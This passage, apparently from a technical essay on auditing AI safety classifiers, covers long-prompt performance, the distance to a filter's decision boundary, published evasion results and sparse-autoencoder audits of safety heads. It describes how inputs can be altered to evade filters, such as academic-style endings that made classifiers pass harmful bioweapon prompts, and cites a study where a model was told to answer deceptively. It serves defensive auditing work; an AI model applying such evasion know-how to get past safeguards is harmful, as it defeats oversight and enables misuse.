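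Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested kNNGuard with two small language models. On harmful-content prompts from Aegis 2.0, the activation part had an average AUC of 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 for prompts of more than 1,000. The next table shows the results on the longer prompts as Ronchetti added one repair at a time.

| Version | Activations | Embeddings | Combined |
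|---|---|---|---|
| Short stored examples | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Long stored examples for long prompts | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Also an encoder that reads the whole prompt | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| Also scoring every 256 tokens | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

The first repair, storing a second set of long examples, requires the fewest resources and gave the best combined result. A model's activations at the last token change with the length of the text, so a long harmless prompt may not resemble any short example. Adding long examples makes the comparison fairer. The last repair scores the prompt at every 256th token and averages the two highest scores, much like Google's windows.

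The embedding part got worse when Ronchetti replaced MiniLM, which processes only the first 256 tokens, with an encoder that processes the whole prompt. MiniLM lost little by leaving out the rest because the long Aegis prompts are harmful throughout. The first, middle and last 256 tokens each gave an AUC between 0.81 and 0.88. So the audit, unlike Google's test, does not show whether windows can find one harmful paragraph in a long, otherwise harmless document.

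Window scores did not help with checking whether an answer agrees with a source passage. With long stored examples, the activation part had an AUC of 0.607 on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, and scoring at intervals lowered it to 0.562. The answer comes at the end of these inputs, so activations from earlier positions contain no information about it. Window scores suit harm that is visible in one place, but not harm that depends on comparing distant parts of a text.

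Length may not explain the whole decline on that second task. Ronchetti took the short stored examples from one dataset and the long ones from two others, so source and length changed together. The similarity between new harmless inputs and the short examples also did not fall steadily as the inputs got longer. With the Qwen model, it fell from 0.840 for short inputs to 0.179 for medium ones, then rose to 0.255 for long ones.

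### Distance from the decision boundary

Most of the tests above use inputs that nobody designed to defeat the filter. Someone who wants to evade a filter needs to know how far an input is from the point where the verdict changes. For a linear head with its threshold at 0.5, the verdict changes when w·z + b = 0. Adding a vector δ to the embedding changes the total by w·δ, which is never larger in size than ‖w‖ ‖δ‖. The smallest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length

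|w·z + b| / ‖w‖,

and it points straight along w or against it.

Message A from the first example had a total of 1.5 with w = (2, −1), so its distance is 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.67. Doubling w and b raises its total to 3 and its score from 0.82 to 0.95, but the distance is still 3/√20 ≈ 0.67. A more confident score therefore does not mean a message is harder to disguise.

Accuracy on ordinary data doesn't measure this distance either. For example, if ‖w‖ = 1 and every unsafe text in a test set has a total of +0.01 and every safe one has −0.01, the head has perfect accuracy and an AUC of 1.0. A change of length 0.01 can still bring any text to the boundary.

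Random noise is a poor substitute for a deliberate attack because most of it is at right angles to w. In an embedding of d numbers, a random change typically shifts the total by 1/√d as much as a change of the same length aimed along w. With 3,072 numbers, the aimed change shifts the total about 55 times as far.

The formula gives the smallest change to an embedding that could work, but people can change the embedding only by changing the text. There may be no rewording that keeps the harmful meaning and moves the embedding in the right direction. An auditor with the weights can calculate the distances but needs attack tests to learn whether real text can cross them.

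The published tests are not reassuring about filters used alone. Reflex-Guard, at its default threshold, missed all 60 requests that its developers framed to look innocent. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise harmful requests, their preferred probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The probe that uses only the highest-scoring token missed just 4%, but it also flagged most harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Pro got no feedback from the probe while disguising the requests, so an attacker who can see which requests the filter flags might do better. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

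### Ensembles, retraining and limits on attempts

Combining two filters helps most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a guard model agreed less on how to rank attack attempts than two guard models did, and that combining the probe with the guard let through fewer attacks than combining the two guards. Anthropic also argues that a probe is harder to fool because manipulating a model's activations is much harder than manipulating its output. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure it directly. The bounty results are better evidence, because participants attacked a system that included the probe.

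A company can also retrain a filter after someone gets past it. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that the company trained within weeks. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly flags more routine coding requests. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The company does not say whether the new classifier uses a probe.

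Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. By the distance formula, lowering a linear head's threshold on the total by m moves the boundary m/‖w‖ further from every input the head already flags. An evader then has to change a harmful request more to get it past the classifier, but more innocent users get refusals.

Limiting attempts slows evasion. The bounty participants had free access and a financial reason to keep trying, and they still needed 198,000 queries to find one high-risk vulnerability. An operator can restrict or suspend an ordinary account after a few blocked requests. It can also withhold the score when it refuses a request, because exact scores let an outsider work out a linear head's weights. Neither measure stops someone who has many accounts or a copy of the filter to test privately.

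In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude write a short safety assessment of each conversation after it responds. Like a probe, this saves money by reusing what the model has already computed. At a false positive rate of 1%, the self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any harm that both miss. A 1% rate would produce about 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, which is far too many for automatic refusals but may be acceptable for choosing which conversations to examine further.

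An attacker may spread a harmful project over many requests that each look harmless, and a filter that scores one exchange at a time can miss it. In November 2026, Anthropic began a public test of a tool that looks for such patterns across a business customer's requests. The conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

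## Tracing what a head responds to

A wording that gets past a filter shows a little about what the filter's head responds to. An auditor who has the head's weights can look for such weaknesses in the embeddings before anyone exploits them. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which SHIFT used to find the gender features that a profession classifier relied on. In a few studies, sparse autoencoders have exposed cues that the developers had not suspected. But a plausible list of features is only a hypothesis, and some of the published evidence looks weaker once its controls are checked.

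### Two causal questions

An auditor can ask which features change the head's score and which change the behaviour of the model that the head reads, such as whether a chatbot answers a request.

When a filter blocks a harmless message about a gay couple, an auditor has to find out which features raised the score. If the filter is a probe on a language model's activations, a second question is whether those features also affect what the model writes. Anyone who claims that a probe has found the model's own judgement of harm has to show that changing the features changes the model's replies. The second question doesn't apply to LionGuard 2, because its encoder only produces embeddings.

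A language model's activations can represent something completely different from the word it writes next. For example, when a model continues a harassment report that quotes an insult, its activations may represent the insult clearly enough for a toxicity probe to give a high score, even though the next word is harmless, such as "removed".

### Splitting a score into features

A sparse autoencoder first computes an activation fᵢ for each of its features, often thousands of them, most of which are zero for any one input. It then multiplies each activation by that feature's decoder vector dᵢ and adds up the results. Any embedding can therefore be written as

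z = Σ fᵢdᵢ + c + r,

where c is a constant vector and r is the remainder that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. For a linear head, the total before the sigmoid becomes

w·z + b = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·c + w·r + b.

Each feature's contribution is its activation times w·dᵢ. The sum is exact as long as it includes the remainder.

Most published work decomposes the activations of language models, as in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), but the method also works on the output of separate encoders. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) and *Xetrieval* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of text-search systems. In the second, a language model wrote a short description of each feature from the texts that activated it most. An audit of a safety head could go as follows:

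1. Embed a large collection of texts with the filter's encoder and train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. This needs no harm labels.
2. For the messages under study, compute each feature's contribution fᵢ(w·dᵢ) and the remainder's contribution w·r.
3. Read texts that activate the largest contributors, weakly as well as strongly, and write down what each feature seems to represent.
4. Subtract fᵢdᵢ from the embedding and run the unchanged head again. This is an ablation.
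5. Repeat the ablation with random features and compare the effects.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that can be used for the third step. It shows passages that activate a feature and lets the user test whether new text activates it too. It also counts the classifier's right and wrong predictions on the texts that activate the feature, so an auditor can look more closely at features that appear mainly in false alarms.

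The auditor learns nothing new from the fourth step if the head is linear, because the total always falls by exactly fᵢ(w·dᵢ). A real test of a linear head requires changing the text. Ablation is informative for a head with hidden layers, such as LionGuard 2's, where contributions do not simply add up, and inside a language model, where later layers process the altered activations.

Removing random features can be too easy a comparison. If an autoencoder has 16,384 features and 128 are active at a time, a randomly chosen feature has less than a 1% chance of being active on a typical input, so removing it usually does nothing. A fairer control uses random features that are about as active on the same inputs as the features being tested.

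### A three-feature example

The two-dimensional head from earlier has w = (2, −1) and b = −1. It gives message A, at (1.5, 0.5), a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. Suppose an autoencoder with c = 0 finds three features in message A. The features and their activations are invented.

| Part of the embedding | Activation | Vector | w · vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.4 |
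| Addressing the reader as "you" | 1.0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1.0 |
| Polite phrasing | 0.1 | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.1 |
| Remainder | – | (0.5, −0.2) | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The contributions add up to 2.5, and adding b gives 1.5. The "you" feature contributes two and a half times as much as the insult feature, which has the largest w·d but is barely active in this message. An auditor who looked only at the weights would miss this and conclude that the head responds mainly to insults. The auditor should now check whether the head flags harmless messages that address the reader.

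The remainder contributes more than any feature and determines whether the head flags the message, even though the reconstruction, (1.0, 0.7), has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original embedding. If she removes both the insult and "you", the total is still 0.1 and the head still flags the message, for reasons that the features don't explain.

Replacing the embedding with its reconstruction before the ablation would cause a different mistake. The total would drop from 1.5 to 0.3 before she removed any feature, and then to −0.7 when she removed "you". She might then attribute the full drop of 2.2 to "you", which contributes only 1.0. She can avoid this by subtracting the feature from the original embedding, or by measuring the drop from the reconstruction's score, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did.

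### Recognising objects from false positives alone

A simpler test of what a head has learned needs no autoencoder. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied concept activation vectors, the directions that linear heads learn for concepts such as "car" or "horse". They trained heads for 148 kinds of object on activations from ResNet50, an image classifier, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it for each.

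They then ran each head on more pictures without the object until they had 50 false positives, and trained a second head to distinguish these from ordinary negatives. Although the second head was trained on no labelled examples of the object, it recognised the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original head and 50% for guessing. The two heads' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Much of what the original heads had learned was evidently scenery, such as the roads and vegetation that the car heads responded to.

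When a second experiment put the objects on random backgrounds, accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Some of this drop may come from the artificial look of the edited pictures, because accuracy also fell, from 63% to 59%, for heads trained to match the object's outline. The original heads still captured part of the concept, since moving activations along the "dog" direction raised ResNet50's predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time.

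The false-positive test should also work for safety heads with little extra effort. An auditor would collect safe messages that the deployed head flags, train a second head to separate them from other safe messages, and test it on unsafe ones. If the second head did nearly as well as the deployed one, most of the deployed head's accuracy could come from features that merely accompany harm. People would first have to check the false positives carefully, since any unsafe messages mislabelled as safe would give the second head real examples of harm.

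### Academic formatting in a bioweapons classifier

An early use of sparse autoencoders on a safety classifier exposed a confound of this kind. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic described preliminary experiments in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They used synthetic prompts to train linear classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, some on a language model's raw activations and others on its autoencoder features.

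One feature with a large weight towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. It was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, mostly harmless ones. The classifier had learned a real pattern in its training data that is unrelated to whether a request is dangerous.

The researchers then used this finding to predict errors. They took 300 harmful prompts that the classifiers had scored as harmful and added three academic-style endings to each. Both kinds of classifier rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. The classifier on raw activations had never used the autoencoder, so the weakness was in the data and not just in one classifier. For comparison, the researchers built endings from the texts that triggered the most heavily weighted raw activations, which were thank-you phrases. These worked far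 less well, though the academic endings were longer, which may account for part of the difference.

Removing the feature and retraining the classifier lowered performance on several synthetic test sets but did not change it on prompts written by people. We would expect this if the synthetic sets contained the same confound. A developer who judged the repair by those sets would have wrongly restored the feature.

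### Slurs at the first layer of a toxicity probe

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced a toxicity probe back through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. This let them trace how a feature in an early layer affected the probe's score at layer 22, where the probe was 90% accurate.

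Two features from the first layer accounted for most of the signal. The researchers describe one as responding to insults about mental capacity and the other as responding to strong expletives and slurs. Each was present in about half of the prompts, and the predicted score shifted by more than 17 points when either was active.

This fits the training data better than Palit and colleagues' explanation does. The data pair toxic sentences with polite rewrites on the same topic, which they say forces the probe to detect intent to harm. But a polite rewrite usually removes the offensive words, so the probe can tell the two apart almost entirely by those words.

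Their descriptions of features also need caution. They label one feature as expletives and slurs in the toxicity data, but the same feature appears in 87 of 100 film-review prompts, where they say it represents the style of film reviews. It is therefore very unlikely to detect only slurs. A label based on the top examples from one dataset can be convincing and still fail on another.

To separate the two causal questions, the researchers removed three sets of features and recorded the probe's score and whether the model's most likely next token changed.

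| Features removed | Approximate number | Probe's score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 102.5 | 0% |
| Those that affect only the probe | 190 | 41.3 | 0% |
| Those that affect only the next token | 347 | 101.8 | 100% |
| Those that affect both | 166 | 36.5 | 38% |

The selection partly guarantees this split, because the researchers chose each set for its estimated influence on one target and not the other. They also did not compare these sets with random sets of the same size, and removing any 347 features might change the next token. Still, the result shows that a probe's score can fall by more than half while the model's next token stays the same.

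### Features that move the score and features that move the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used better controls. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a probe that separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They ranked 16,384 autoencoder features by alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and again by how much a small change in the feature would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

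Removing features from both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it. Ranking features on one half of the data and testing them on the other gave the same order but a much smaller gap, with flip rates of 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%.

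They also compared sets of 16 features chosen in different ways.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The last column matters for a filter. Features chosen by contribution, which combines activation and alignment, changed the probe's score more than twice as much as those chosen by alignment alone. This is partly because the researchers trained the selection to reproduce the probe's score, but the result still supports multiplying w·dᵢ by the activation. For claims about the model, the relevant column is the middle one, where the features high on both lists did well although they hardly changed the probe's score.

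In one test, removing the features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The features had pushed the model towards "True", so the flips don't show that anyone found its mechanism for deception.

Tiwari and colleagues left out a second probe because its most important features depended on an arbitrary training choice. The probe's training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% as they strengthened the penalty on large weights, but the overlap between its top 30 features and those of the unpenalised version dropped to 7%. An auditor can still trace a deployed head, because its weights are fixed, but she can't assume that her findings apply to the next version, even if it is equally accurate.

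### Removing a feature from a guard model

Geometry was an equally poor guide in a study of LlavaGuard, a guard model that examines images and text together. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied implicit toxicity, which arises when an image and a text are harmless separately but harmful together. They trained a classifier on LlavaGuard's autoencoder features to label inputs as benign, explicitly toxic or implicitly toxic, and then removed single features.

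| Feature removed | Cosine with the average benign activation | Fall in implicit-toxicity score | Benign score of benign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0 points | 78% |
| Number 8180 | 0.129 | 87 points | 0% |
| Number 1519 | 0.833 | 87 points | 100% |

Removing feature 8180 destroyed the classifier's ability to recognise benign inputs, while removing feature 1519 left it intact, even though 8180 overlaps less with typical benign activations and so might seem safer to remove. Removing the feature that responded most strongly to the combination of image and text had no effect, because the classifier did not use it. In a second model, Qwen3.5, the researchers found no feature whose removal suppressed the implicit-toxicity score without harming the recognition of benign inputs.

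The effect on the classifier was also a poor indicator of behaviour. When the researchers weakened the selected directions while LlavaGuard generated responses, the share judged unsafe fell only from 95.5% to 92.0% according to one AI judge, and from 91.0% to 83.5% according to another. Weakening directions is a gentler edit than deleting a feature, so the comparison is rough, but the classifier's score can drop to zero without a large drop in unsafe output.

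### An attention head that recovers lost accuracy

Researchers can also ablate parts of the encoder. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for the attention heads behind adversarial errors in toxicity classifiers. They fine-tuned two small language encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on two datasets, so the encoders were not frozen. They then substituted words to make the classifiers fail, and switched off each of the 144 attention heads in turn.

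The largest effect came from RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. Accuracy on the successfully altered comments was 0.2%, and switching off one attention head raised it by 70.4 percentage points. When the researchers chose the head using half of the examples and tested it on the other half, the result differed by less than one point.

The classifier did recover, but probably not by getting better at catching disguised abuse. Of the 7,400 comments the researchers tried to alter, only 583 were toxic. The attack succeeded on 2,415, so at least 1,832 of those (76%) were harmless comments that the classifier had started to flag. A program that never flags anything would score at least 76% on those 2,415 comments, better than the repaired classifier's 71%.

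Furniturewala and Zubiaga's own follow-up supports this reading. They found that the attention heads they switched off detect toxic text. Switching off the two most vulnerable heads in this classifier lowered accuracy on unaltered comments by 1.7 points when 10% of the comments were toxic, and by 36.9 points when 90% were. The small drop they emphasise, at most 0.6 points, comes from a test set with few toxic comments.

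The method would be harder to use with a frozen encoder. Nobody trained its attention heads to detect toxicity, so the signal may not be concentrated in a single head. Switching off a head would also change the embeddings for every other classifier that shares the encoder, and GovTech could not switch off a head in OpenAI's encoder.

### What would count as verification

An auditor should expect an explanation of a head to pass three tests.

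The first is predicting errors on new inputs. In the three-feature example, changing "you" to "they" in harmless messages should lower the total by about 1.0 wherever the "you" feature was fully active. She should write that number down before running the test. If the total falls by only 0.2, she has misread the feature or the rewrite changed something else. The academic endings at Anthropic are the best example, because a description of one feature led to hundreds of predicted failures, including in a classifier that did not use the feature. She should also check whether a list of words predicts the errors equally well. If it does, the autoencoder has added little.

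The ablation also has to be selective. It should change the verdicts that the explanation covers, leave the others alone, and have a larger effect than removing random features of similar activity. Feature 1519 in LlavaGuard meets most of this standard, and feature 8180 fails it. On a balanced test set, switching off RoBERTa's attention head makes the classifier worse at detecting toxic comments, although the ablation looks selective on ordinary traffic. For a moderation filter, the auditor should report the effect on each category of harm and each group of people.

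Finally, the auditor should check that different methods agree, since they may not. She can train a second autoencoder, compare its features with a simple difference of means, and edit the text directly. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the effects implied by a probe with measured effects on language models. Even when the signs matched, the probe overstated the effect by a median factor of about 7.5 to 11. In 213 of the 548 cases where removing a feature had a non-negligible effect, the feature was never active at the final token, the only position the probe read.

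None of the experiments above applies all three tests to a safety head on a separate frozen encoder. LionGuard 2 would be a practical place to try this because its head is public. Training the autoencoder need not take long. Park and colleagues trained theirs in 28 minutes on one GPU, although extracting the activations had taken 15 hours on four.

### Incomplete and unstable dictionaries

Critics doubt that an autoencoder's dictionary, as the set of features it learns is often called, is complete. Bricken and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on what their features failed to reconstruct did about as well as one trained on the features. They suggest that training shrinks the activations, which leaves traces of every feature in the unreconstructed remainder. Whatever the reason, a list of features may cover only part of what a head can use.

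Good reconstruction also does not show that an autoencoder has learned the true features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the autoencoders recovered the full set of true features. The closest learned features typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the true ones.

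This problem has a partial answer for a filter, because the auditor only needs a description that predicts the head's score, not the encoder's true features, and she can measure how much that description omits. With a linear head, she reports w·r, the remainder's contribution to the score, for every message. With hidden layers, she compares the head's verdicts on the original embeddings with its verdicts on the reconstructions. If the remainder often decides the verdict, she should say that she can't explain the head. She should also examine features in pairs, because a dictionary can split a feature that the head stores as distance from a centre, as in BlueDot's puzzle.

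Dictionaries also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that runs differing only in their random starting point shared just 30% of their features in one large autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reply that recurring features carry most of the information relevant to prediction, while the unstable ones matter little individually. That is a good reason to train several autoencoders and report only the features that recur. It is less reassuring for causal tests, because in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), 13 of 15 dictionaries gave worse control over the model than a simple difference of means, and the variation between random starts was larger than the effect under study.

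Evidence may also be spread over many features, so removing one does almost nothing. In the aircraft study, removing a selected feature lowered the correct class's total by only 0.098 on average. Removing larger groups of features helps reveal this kind of evidence. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing the 500 most heavily weighted features cut one head's accuracy from 19.3% to 8.5%. That study kept the head's weights fixed, which matters because a retrained head could get the same information from other features.

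### Unrealistic ablated states

Setting a feature to zero can produce a vector that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, where a network's behavior may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

Something like this may have happened in the LlavaGuard study. Removing the eight top-ranked features preserved the benign score, but removing 16 made the classifier label every benign input explicitly toxic, and removing 32 made it label them all implicitly toxic. The extra features are unlikely to carry those meanings. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether removing only the top-ranked feature makes benign inputs look explicitly or implicitly toxic.

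*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews several ways to reduce the problem. Researchers can replace a feature's activation with its value from another real input instead of with zero, choose the replacement that distorts the network least, or move the edited activations back towards the natural range. Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty that keeps edited activations closer to normal ones.

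Unrealistic vectors are less of a problem for a linear head, because the same formula applies to every vector and a feature's computed contribution stays correct. But there may not be any message that could lose that feature and keep all the others. The auditor can find out by rewriting real messages and embedding them again.
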